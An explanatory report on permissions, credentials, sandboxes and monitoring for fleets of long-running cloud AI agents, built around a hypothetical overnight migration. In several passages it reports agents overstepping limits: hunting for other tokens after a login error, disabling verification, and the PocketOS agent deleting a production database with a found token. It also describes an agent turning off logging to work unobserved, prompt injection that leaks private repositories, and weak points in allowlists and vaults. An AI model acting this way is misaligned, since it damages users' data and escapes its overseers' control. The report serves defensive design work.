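# Permissions and monitoring for fleets of long-running cloud AI agents

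## How cloud agents work and where permissions and monitoring attach

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again, until it finishes or something stops it. It can run commands, edit files and send requests to other companies' services. A cloud agent does this on machines in a data centre instead of on its user's computer, and it can keep going for hours after the user has gone home. A fleet is many such agents running under one person or organisation. *Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's launch announcement for its hosted agent service, describes one example. Notion, which makes software for shared documents and task lists, lets its customers hand tasks to Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and dozens of these tasks can run in parallel.

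Agents need access to code, data and accounts to be very useful, but that access also makes their errors more harmful. Permissions set what an agent may do, while monitoring lets people or other software see what it is doing and step in. Both attach at particular points in the software that runs the agent.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into text. When Anthropic opened its models to developers in 2023, each request produced one response and the developer's own program decided what came next, as Anthropic recounts in *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). An agent needs a loop around the model, and the software that runs this loop is the harness. One turn goes like this:

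1. The harness sends the model the task, the history so far and a list of available tools.
2. The model answers with a tool call, which names a tool and gives the input for it.
3. The harness checks the call against a permission policy, a rule that says whether to run it, refuse it or hold it for approval.
4. A call that passes goes to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent can reach) or to an outside service, such as the company's ticketing system.
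5. The result comes back as text. The harness records the call and the result in a log and adds the result to what the model will read next.

The loop then repeats. A session is one continuous run of one agent, with its own history and settings. The model has no direct access to files or networks. It can act only through tool calls, which the harness can refuse.

A tool call can also start a sub-agent, which runs its own loop and reports back. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 sub-agents, each with a separate copy of the files, according to its documentation. A fleet can therefore grow without anyone adding agents by hand.

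### Why the harness runs apart from the code

Anthropic's first design for its hosted service put the harness, the log and the code that Claude wrote into a single container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. This was easy to build, but Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* mostly explains why the engineers gave it up. When a container failed, its session was lost. When a container stopped responding, the engineers could not tell whether the problem was in the harness, the network or the container. To find out, they had to open a shell on a machine that often held customer data. All sessions had to wait for their containers to start, even sessions that never ran any code.

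The security problem was worse, because tokens, the credentials that let their holder use a service, sat in the same container as unreviewed code. An attacker who planted instructions in something the agent read only had to get the agent to look inside its own container. With the tokens, the attacker could start new sessions that had no restrictions.

Narrower tokens would have reduced the damage. Anthropic objects that a narrow token relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do with it, and that such assumptions become outdated. For example, its harness had a workaround for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up work early as it neared the limit of its context window. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the workaround became unnecessary. This is a reason not to rely on narrow tokens alone, but it hardly justifies issuing broad ones.

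The engineers split the container into parts. The harness now runs separately and calls the sandbox like any other tool, while the log is stored outside both. If a container dies, the model gets a failed tool call and can ask for a new container. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Generated code cannot reach the tokens. By Anthropic's own measurements, the median wait for a first response fell by roughly 60%, and by more than 90% in the slowest cases.

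The split puts the permission checks and the record out of the agent's reach. The agent's code might alter a check that ran inside the container, and a log kept there would be lost with it. The drawback is that the provider keeps a great deal of data. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the company stores each session's history until the customer deletes it, even when the customer runs the sandbox on its own machines. The service therefore does not qualify for Anthropic's zero-retention terms or for the agreements that cover data under US health-privacy law.

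Under this design, the loop keeps running on the provider's servers and adding to the log after the user closes their laptop, so anyone who wants to stop a fleet has to do it deliberately. A user who reconnects can fetch the full history, send the agent a new instruction or interrupt it.

### One tool call in a fleet of fifty

A hypothetical online retailer runs 50 separate services, all built on an outdated framework. At 9 p.m. an engineer starts 50 agents, one per service. Each agent must move its service to the new framework, run the tests and submit the change for review by 7 a.m. At 2 tool calls a minute, each agent makes 1,200 calls over the 10 hours, and the fleet makes 60,000.

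The machines cost at most $40 for the night, at Anthropic's rate of $0.08 per session-hour of running time. The model's usage is extra and can cost far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the daily use of coding agents by the company's median researcher in October at $2,400 at list prices.

At 2:14 the agent on the billing service finds its tests failing, because the database lacks a column that the new code expects. The model proposes a shell command that would add the column. Suppose the harness works like the one in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where a model stands in for the human approver. The command then meets these points of control:

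1. The engineer could have ruled it out at 9 o'clock. The agent's configuration lists its tools, and an agent without a shell tool cannot run shell commands.
2. The harness sorts the call. File reads and searches run at once, and so do edits inside the project folder, which a person can review later. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the starting of sub-agents go to an approval classifier, the model that decides in a person's place, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them.
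3. If the classifier refuses, the harness passes the reason back and the agent looks for a safer route. After 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and turns to a person. With no interface through which to ask one, it ends the run.
4. If the classifier approves, the command runs in the sandbox, whose network rules settle whether it can reach the database at all.
5. The database demands a credential. The credential's scope, meaning the operations and resources it covers, settles whether the agent may alter tables or only read them.
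6. The result comes back through a filter that looks for planted instructions and, if it finds any, attaches a warning before the agent reads the text.
7. The harness writes the event to the log, which feeds the dashboards and any monitor, an automated system that reads an agent's actions and raises alerts or pauses sessions.
8. At 7 a person reviews the new billing code before it joins the company's main codebase.

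Only controls that act before the command runs can prevent harm. If the agent was using the live database instead of a test copy, the reviewer can still reject the code at 7, but the command already changed the customers' records at 2:14.

The count of 60,000 also understates what the fleet does. One tool call can start a script that rewrites ten thousand files, but the harness receives a single request. Anthropic instructs its classifier to check a script's contents as well as the command that launches it. This helps, but reading a script is a weaker safeguard than confining it, because the sandbox and the credential's scope apply to every operation the script performs.

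### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons, and keeps an internal log of incidents from which it draws some of its examples.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve. In one logged case, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens it might use. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like competent problem-solving.

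In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has the facts wrong. The billing agent would make one if it mistook the live database for a test copy. In a similar incident, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

Prompt injection redirects an agent with someone else's instructions. For example, a file in one of the retailer's code folders might contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to send the service's passwords to an outside address.

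Last, the agent may pursue a goal of its own. A hypothetical example is a migration agent that switches off logging on its machine to work unobserved, when nothing in the task calls for it. Anthropic wrote that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice at the time, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the classifier, but that it tests every model for this before release.

Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That seems right for a single tool call, but what the operator should do next may depend on the cause. A mistaken agent may need only a correction. An injected agent suggests the other 49 are at risk, since they may read the same file. An agent with its own goal could try again somewhere less closely watched. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of those from internal testing.

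### How long agents can work

By late 2025, Anthropic was reporting that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours on a chat application, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up the development of AI). A ten-hour night is well within that, but an agent can run all night and still fail at its task. More useful measurements track how often an agent completes tasks that would take a skilled person a given amount of time.

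OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

These are a company's estimates about its own staff's work, and other methods give very different answers. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower METR's figures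 by a factor of 2.3. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google, whereas METR's benchmark gave 4 hours at that success rate for the best model of early 2026.

Part of the gap arises because benchmark problems are self-contained and easy to mark, unlike most office work. A software migration with a good set of tests probably falls in between. OpenAI's numbers are the better guide for the retailer because they describe real work, although that work is research rather than migration.

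If each of the 50 services is a two-to-four-hour job for a person, a 46% success rate means about 23 agents finish unaided and 27 do not. The 27 matter for safety as well as for the schedule, because agents that get stuck are more likely to try risky workarounds. Anthropic's agent looked for other tokens after a login error, and another agent in the same log retried a deployment with verification switched off after a safety check failed.

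### What changes over ten hours

An attentive user with one agent can read each tool call before it runs, but the retailer's fleet makes 100 calls a minute while the engineer sleeps. If the harness holds the billing agent's command at 2:14 for human approval, the agent sits idle until morning, so the engineer has a strong reason to approve whole categories of action in advance.

Small risks also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in 10,000 is harmful and that the calls are independent. A single session of 1,200 calls then has an 11% chance of including at least one harmful call. Across 60,000 calls overnight, the expected number is six, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 400. Independence is a generous assumption, because the 50 agents share a model and a set of instructions, so an ambiguous sentence that misleads one of them may mislead them all.

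Harm can also build up from steps that are each acceptable. For example, an agent might read a file of customer records to understand its format, copy a few rows into a test, and submit the test with the rest of its work. This puts customer data in the company's code, but a check that looks at one step at a time may find nothing wrong.

A long session can also produce more text than the model can take in at once. The harness then summarises or drops older material, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to know in advance which parts later steps will need. For example, a 9 a.m. instruction to leave the payments table alone may be missing from the text the model is given at 4 p.m., even if it is still in the log.

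Permissions, by contrast, last until they expire or someone revokes them. The engineer might give the billing agent write access to a database because the first hour's work requires it. That work ends at 10, but the agent still has the access at 7 the next morning unless someone set an expiry or revoked it. Anyone who has redirected the agent in the meantime can use that access too.

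## Granting access: identities, credentials and tools

At 2:14 the billing agent sends a command to the database, which requires a credential to run anything. The engineer chose that credential at 9 p.m., perhaps without much thought. It determines what the agent can do to the database and whose name goes into the log.

### Whose authority the agent uses

The quickest option is to let the agent use the engineer's own login. The agent can then do everything the engineer can do. For a senior engineer, that may include reading other teams' code and changing the settings of the live shop, neither of which a billing migration needs. The log also records the agent's commands under the engineer's name, so a reviewer can't tell from the name who ran a command. If fifty agents share the login, the reviewer can't tell them apart either.

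Companies have long used service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, for programs that do the same job every night. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) says these accounts suit agents less well, because an agent picks its tools as it works and what it reads affects what it does next. If all 50 agents share one account, it needs the combined permissions of all 50 migrations, so the billing agent can also write to the warehouse database. The log shows that the account acted, but not which agent used it or who started that agent.

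The remaining option is to give each agent its own identity and record the person it acts for. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) notes that industry guidance now recommends a dedicated identity for each agent. The agent can then be given only the permissions that the engineer has and the migration needs.

Without that overlap, giving an agent its own identity can make things worse. Suppose the agent has broad rights and a contractor has no access to payment records. The contractor could ask the agent to summarise the records, and the agent would read them using its own credential. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

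Surapani and colleagues want an identity record, for accountability, to cover the running agent, its operator, the person who authorised it, its tools, scope and expiry time, and the evidence needed to reconstruct its actions. With such a record, the retailer could show that the billing agent altered a table at 2:14 while acting for a named engineer.

The drawback is the administrative work, since someone has to create 50 identities and retire them in the morning. An outside service may also recognise the company's agent platform but have no information about the engineer behind the request. If registration is slow, staff will run unregistered agents on whatever keys they have. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents, and argue that the approved route has to be easier than the unapproved one. Avoiding paperwork is still a poor reason to choose a shared account for a fleet, because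 no one can reconstruct the missing names later.

### OAuth scopes and short-lived tokens

Suppose the retailer keeps its code on GitHub, a service that stores code for many companies. The engineer could give each agent a GitHub password, but a password opens the whole account and keeps working until someone changes it. OAuth is a widely used standard that avoids this. It works roughly as follows:

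1. The harness sends the engineer to GitHub's own login page with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The engineer signs in there and approves the list. The harness never receives the password.
3. GitHub issues an access token, which works only for the approved scopes and only until a set time.
4. The harness attaches the token to each request. GitHub checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the operation.
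5. When the token expires, the harness asks the engineer again or presents a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that serves only to obtain new access tokens.

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy. Some services therefore require the sender to prove that it also holds a second secret, so a stolen token is useless without it. Making tokens expire quickly is a simpler precaution. GitHub can issue registered apps tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories (a repository is a project's code and its history). Over the ten-hour night, each agent would use 10 of these tokens, and the fleet would use 500.

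A thief who copies such a token can use it for at most an hour. The agent keeps its access beyond that because the harness keeps renewing the token, so the short lifetime limits the agent only if something checks at each renewal whether the agent should still have access.

Scope matters more for what the agent can do, and it is often very broad. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that uses an older type of GitHub personal token with the "repo" scope. GitHub's standard connection for agents gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, for every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. Attackers can exploit the extra access. In an attack that security researchers reported in 2025, text planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents.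 A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this.

Even a narrow scope leaves out most of what the user meant. A scope such as "files.read" does not limit which documents the agent reads, why or how often it reads them, or who receives the contents, and it does not expire when the task ends. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, makes the same criticism using the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, where OAuth grants the agent the power to make transfers in general.

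An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry the details of a single transaction. Surapani and colleagues think it helps but is not enough, because someone still has to turn a request in ordinary language into those details.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token could also delete volumes. The company's most recent backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. Railway later recovered the data.

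Crane gave this account as a customer and had reasons to stress his suppliers' part in the incident. The important point, however, is that the token could do more than its purpose required. The agent behaved like one in Anthropic's incident log that went looking for other tokens after a login error, and operators should expect some agents to do this. If the token could only have edited domains, the agent would have received an error message.

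Limiting the token's lifetime to one hour would have helped only if nobody was renewing it. Giving the agent its own identity would not have helped, because the agent was using a credential that PocketOS had never issued to it. The token should not have been stored in a file the agent could read.

### Keeping the key out of the sandbox

A credential vault deals with that last problem. The vault is a protected store outside the sandbox, and the sandbox holds only a placeholder, a meaningless string in the place where the key would be. Take a key for the retailer's ticketing system:

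1. The engineer puts the real key in the vault and lists the domains that may receive it, here only the ticketing system's address.
2. The agent's code sends a request with the placeholder in it.
3. The request leaves through a proxy, a program at the network boundary that relays traffic.
4. The proxy checks the destination. If the address is on the list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. For any other address, the key stays in the vault.

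This prevents theft of the key. If a planted instruction causes the billing agent to send its passwords to an outside address, the attacker receives a useless string. The key also cannot end up in the submitted code or in the text the model reads, unless the service repeats it in a reply.

A vault does not stop an agent from misusing its access to an approved domain. The proxy adds the key to every request for that domain, whether the request closes one ticket or deletes them all. The service receives a valid key either way, so it cannot tell whether the agent is following an attacker's instruction. In the GitHub attack, the agent both read from and published to GitHub, so a vault that approved GitHub's domain would have let the whole attack through without revealing the key. Likewise, a vault could have kept the PocketOS token out of that file, but the deletion would still have worked if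 the proxy had attached the same token to the agent's requests to Railway.

Swapping a string works for simple web requests, but a database login often uses the password in a calculation, so the proxy has to carry out the login itself. Tool servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services, may keep their own keys, and each server can use the full scope of every key it holds. A company that moves its keys into a vault should also look for keys stored on these servers.

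### Levels of least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should get only the access its task needs. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents at five levels: the tool inventory, the invocation, the argument, the data and delegation. The last concerns what a sub-agent receives from the agent that starts it. The other four might look like this for the billing agent:

| Level | What it limits | A setting for the billing agent |
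|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent has | File editor, test runner, a tool for changing database tables and one for submitting code; no email, payment or deployment tools |
| Invocation | When it may call a tool | It may submit code only after the tests pass, and only once |
| Argument | What inputs the tool accepts | The table tool accepts only the billing service's test database |
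| Data | What information it can reach | The test database holds invented customers, with no real names or card numbers |

The argument level matters most at 2:14. The agent needs to add a column, so a rule against changing tables would stop its work. A rule limiting which database it may change would protect the live records and let the work continue. The data level does not help here because the danger is in what the command changes, not what it reads. It would help with the customer rows that an agent copies into a test.

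A shell undermines this arrangement because its argument can be any program. Even a short list of tools may allow almost anything if it includes a shell. If the retailer wants to limit arguments, it has to replace the shell with narrower tools where it can and otherwise rely on the sandbox and the credential's scope.

The levels also apply to each call separately, although some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that reads strangers' text, holds private data and can write to the outside world can leak that data, even if each permission is reasonable for its task. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that limiting this accumulation of permissions was among the main unsolved problems.

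### Why the right scope is hard to know in advance

"Migrate the billing service" is a goal without a list of the files, tables and operations involved, so the agent works out what it needs only as it goes. The engineer did not know at 9 p.m. about the missing column. GitHub's finer-grained tokens have the same problem. A token that can only read one repository is right for summarising its issues, but the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after may involve another repository.

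Overly broad permissions also don't get corrected through use. When an agent lacks a permission, it fails visibly and somebody adds it, but an unused permission causes no error and stays. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. People and conventional programs built up that excess before fleets of agents were common.

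A task may have no single smallest sufficient permission. Suppose an agent needs to read one file, and the service offers two permissions that would allow it. One covers every file in a single folder, and the other covers recently changed files in all folders. Neither contains the other, so neither is the minimum. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for such cases in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. The smallest sufficient grant was not unique for 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services. The tasks were generated, so the share in real work may differ. Risk ratings often don't settle which grant to choose. For example, Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (the separate operations a service offers) and one that reaches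 11.

Permissions that are too tight also cause problems. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents on command-line tasks under successively stricter company policies, which covered narrow credentials, restricted network traffic and read-only file systems. Under the strictest, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167.3%, depending on the model. As a crude illustration, if the retailer's fleet lost 18 points from its 46% success rate, about 14 migrations would finish unaided instead of 23. An engineer who saw that drop would be tempted to issue broad tokens the next night.

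### Working out permissions from the task

Several researchers are trying to make software derive the permissions from the task, so that the engineer does not have to guess them. MiniScope, described by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues in 2025, works out which permissions contain others, then limits the agent to the authority the task requires. This should work well when one permission contains another, but neither of the two folder permissions above contains the other, so such a system would need another rule to choose between them.

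PAuth goes further and removes the separate step of granting permission. Submitting a task in ordinary language authorises only the operations that the task implies. "Send $100 to Bob" would authorise one $100 transfer to Bob. This design suits requests that state their own limits. It is less clear how PAuth would handle the billing migration, where the request mentions neither a database nor a column, and someone or something has to decide whether altering a table is part of the job.

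A model could decide what access an agent gets. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, the model receives the instruction and the environment and must write a policy for which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs check whether the task can succeed under the model's policy and whether an attack can succeed under it.

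Leading models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task needed and also included sensitive ones it did not need. A developer therefore could not correct for a model's errors simply by loosening or tightening all its policies. In the fleet, such a policy could leave the billing agent stuck at 2:14 because it lacks access to one file, while giving it access to customer data that it never uses.

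More reasoning time did not solve the problem. It made each model more consistent in its own error, which was either granting too much access and leaving itself open to attack, or granting too little and failing at tasks. Yan and colleagues think the difficulty lies in writing the policy in one go, because the model has to find everything the task needs and reject everything else at the same time. They instead had the model simulate the task step by step and list all the access it might require, then examine each entry and remove what it could not justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had granted too little access, and made attacks less successful for every model they tested.

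The retailer could easily copy this split by having a model draft a policy for each of the 50 services and the engineer review the entries that touch customer data or live systems. I would not let an agent grant itself access based on its own draft, because the errors AuthBench found include errors in sensitive permissions, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

### Lending access for part of a task

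If nobody can predict which permissions an agent will need, the system can wait to grant them until the agent needs them. This approach, called just-in-time access, requires two credentials. The first only proves which machine is asking. The second carries the authority to act, and the issuer grants it after checking the person, the policy and the request. A single credential that did both jobs would give its holder the broad standing access that the system is meant to prevent.

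Parkinson and colleagues propose a version that limits temporary access with a budget. An agent starts with a small baseline of access, and its owner sets an outer limit. The agent can temporarily get access between the two, and each minute of it uses up part of a budget that refills over time. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. Access with a higher weight has a shorter maximum duration, so the agent can hold read access for up to 60 minutes but write access for only 20.

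The price also rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination, which here has three parts: untrusted content, sensitive data and a channel that reaches outside or changes something. If φ is the share of these parts that the session has acquired, the issuer multiplies the price by 1/(1 − φ). One part gives a multiplier of 1.5 and two give 3. The issuer always refuses the third. Returning the access does not lower φ, because what the agent has read is still in the model's context.

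For example, an agent that has read public comments on a repository has been exposed to untrusted content. Its read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds an outside channel, so read and write access together use (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. An agent that holds both for 20 minutes uses 240 units. An agent that starts with read access, requests write access when it has found the fault and gives up both when it has finished uses 93 units, including a small addition for repeated requests, and holds write access for six minutes.

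These numbers come from a simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. They have not tried it on real agents. The guarantees also hold only if every route to a resource passes through the issuer. That condition would have failed at PocketOS, where a usable token was stored in a file.

For the billing agent, a loan at 2:14 would give write access for 20 minutes instead of the nearly five hours left in the night. That leaves much less time for the agent to make a later mistake or for an attacker to exploit the access. It does not protect the live database if the command the agent borrowed the access to run is itself wrong. Parkinson and colleagues accept that a leak can take seconds, and would forbid irreversible operations or require approval for each use.

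### When the agent chooses between tools

The pricing scheme also assumes that an agent will take the cheaper option if it can see the price. There is some reason to doubt this. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), cited by Parkinson and colleagues, reports that 6 of 11 agents chose needlessly powerful tools in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios, although the setting was artificial.

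Each scenario in the ToolPrivBench benchmark gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, all of which can complete it. In one, the task is to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three standard tools use the normal personnel process, with its checks and notifications. The other three are more powerful and can, for instance, write directly to the database. The benchmark injects temporary errors into the standard tools and gives the agent five turns. A case counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool while it still has a standard one to try.

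Errors drove much of the behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one after a single standard-tool failure in 13 scenarios and after two failures in 35. The billing agent at 2:14, with its tests failing, is in a similar position. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, since these tasks contained nothing harmful to refuse. One such method cut the harmfulness score of a small Qwen model from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

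*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. It also tested adding a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10", and an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry before moving to a more powerful one. The table covers the seven models in both studies.

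| Model | Over-privileged choices, Yang and colleagues | Same measure, re-run | Any use of a powerful tool, re-run | Finished without a powerful tool, re-run | Same, with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
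| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The re-run included four of the six models that had exceeded 30%, and two of them, Llama and DeepSeek, fell well below that threshold. The two studies used different tool orders and served the models differently, so the "6 of 11" count is not very robust.

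The benchmark may still understate the problem because it doesn't count uses of powerful tools after the agent has tried every standard tool. In these scenarios, each standard tool works on the second attempt, so any use of a powerful tool was avoidable. If every such use counts, Kimi's rate rises from 18.0% to 87.3%.

Labels alone mostly changed the order in which agents tried tools. With labels, Qwen3.5's rate of over-privileged choices fell by 19.3 percentage points, but the share of scenarios in which it turned to a powerful tool after trying all three standard ones rose by 15.1 points. The content of the labels mattered, since labels giving each tool's response time brought no improvement. Adding the instruction made a larger difference, probably because it told the agent to retry. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5 finished 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool,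 up from 18.8%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios without extra guidance. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping this way is safe, and it would delay the work by a minute if someone were at the keyboard. In an overnight fleet, though, an agent that stops at 2:14 a.m. over a temporary error does nothing until 7 a.m. For this model, the instruction without the labels worked best and raised safe completion to 30.0%.

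Newer models may choose tools better, but the retailer does not have to rely on their choices for most of its fleet. If the billing agent has no tool or credential that can reach the live database, it cannot harm the customers' records, whichever tool it chooses. Labels and a clear instruction to retry take little effort to add, and they are worth adding for the powerful tools that some agents need.

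## Sandboxes and network limits

The retailer can withhold some tools and credentials, but its agents still have to run code. The sandbox limits what that code can reach. The same limits apply whether a command is sensible, mistaken or planted by an attacker, so nobody has to determine which it is.

### What a sandbox isolates

A cloud sandbox starts with standard programming tools and the files the operator supplies, such as a copy of the billing service's code. Programs inside it can't access files or programs elsewhere on the machine, and their network traffic must leave through an exit the platform controls. In the service that Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes, all 50 agents could share one configuration, but each session would get its own new container. If the billing agent wiped its disk, the other 49 would keep running. The agents would still share anything outside their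 containers, such as a test database, which one agent could damage for all of them.

How well a sandbox isolates an agent depends on what separates the agent's code from the physical machine. An ordinary container has its own files and processes but shares a kernel with the others on the machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, disks and network connections, so a flaw in it may let code in one container reach the rest. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel still has to break the hypervisor, the layer that divides the physical machine among the virtual ones. Virtual machines generally provide stronger isolation than containers, but they use more memory and take longer to start.

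Some systems fall in between. Pluto Security, a security company, examined Claude Managed Agents from the inside and found that the agents' containers run under gVisor, a program that intercepts the requests code makes to the kernel. Code in these containers runs with full administrator rights. That would be careless in an ordinary container, but here gVisor separates the code from the host's kernel.

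A stronger barrier helps prevent hostile code run by the agent from escaping, but it doesn't stop a command sent through a permitted route. If the network rules and the credential allow the billing agent to access the live database, it can do the same damage from a virtual machine as from a container.

### How a network allowlist works

An allowlist names the hosts, meaning the servers' addresses, that a sandbox may contact. Suppose the billing agent's code tries to download a package. In Claude Managed Agents, the request goes roughly like this:

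1. The code cannot connect to the internet directly. The container has no way to look up addresses, and a firewall blocks direct connections.
2. The code sends the request to a proxy outside the sandbox, with a signed token that belongs to the session.
3. The proxy compares the host with the session's list. An entry for `example.com` covers only that exact name, while `*.example.com` covers every subdomain but not `example.com` itself.
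4. If the host is on the list, the proxy forwards the request. Otherwise it returns an error that names the blocked host.

Pluto Security tried several ways around these layers, and all of them failed.

The list controls which hosts an agent can reach but not what it does there. An operator can allow `github.com` but not a single repository on it, because the list accepts no paths. *Claude Managed Agents Environments*, a set of personal notes on the documentation, points out that a host that serves downloads may also accept uploads. This is hard to avoid because the setting that lets agents install packages opens 36 hosts, including GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. The retailer's engineer would probably turn it on, since an agent has to download a new framework to move a service to it. A prompt-injected agent could then upload the billing code to a stranger's repository without breaking any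 network rule. A safer option is to keep copies of the needed packages on a company server that only serves downloads, and to allow only that server.

The platform also needs some connections of its own. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* reports that even in limited mode, the service added six hosts to the customer's allowlist, including an error-reporting service and an Anthropic test server. A company that has to document every route out of its systems therefore can't rely on its own list to be complete.

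Tools that run outside the sandbox are another gap. Anthropic's web search and page-fetching tools run on its servers, and in June 2026 the allowlist did not apply to them, so an agent in limited mode could still read any web page, including one with planted instructions. The allowlist now covers both tools in limited mode.

### Defaults in two services

When Pluto Security reviewed Claude Managed Agents in April 2026, an engineer who followed the quickstart got an agent with a shell, full outbound internet access and no approval step. The June version of Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* confirms that unrestricted access was the default. By November the page recommended limited networking, used it in the examples and no longer named a default. Anthropic's technical reference, *Environments*, does not make clear which mode applies when the setting is omitted, so engineers should set it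 explicitly.

Claude Code's cloud sessions, covered in Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, start from a more cautious position.

| | Claude Managed Agents | Claude Code cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | New container for each session | New virtual machine for each session |
| Starting network access | Unrestricted in June 2026; no stated default in November | Limited to package registries and other listed domains |
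| Limited mode with no hosts added and package access off | No hosts, apart from the platform's own | No listed hosts, but some traffic takes other routes |
| Traffic outside the customer's list | Anthropic's infrastructure hosts | GitHub, connectors to outside services, and hosts for which the user has stored a key |
| GitHub access | The package setting opens GitHub as a host | A separate proxy serves GitHub requests for the session's own repositories |

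The separate GitHub proxy improves on a list of hosts by refusing programmatic requests for any repository that the user has not attached to the session. In the 2025 attack that led an agent to publish its user's private repositories, such a proxy would probably have stopped the agent from reading them. However, the proxy doesn't control which branches an agent may change in an attached repository, so the retailer has to protect its main branch through GitHub's settings.

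Anthropic built the two services for different users, so their defaults differed. Developers who build a product on Managed Agents set its permissions in code, and in April Pluto Security found no central setting that let a company impose a stricter baseline on all its teams. An engineer could therefore give 50 agents open internet access without anyone else's approval.

### Self-hosted sandboxes

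The retailer's test database probably sits behind a firewall, where a sandbox in Anthropic's data centre cannot reach it. One solution is a private tunnel to a tool server in front of the database. Another is to run the sandbox inside the retailer's own network. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the second arrangement:

1. The engineer starts a session, and Anthropic puts it in a queue.
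2. A worker, a program on the retailer's machines, claims the session.
3. The model runs at Anthropic and requests tool calls.
4. The worker runs each call locally and sends the result back.

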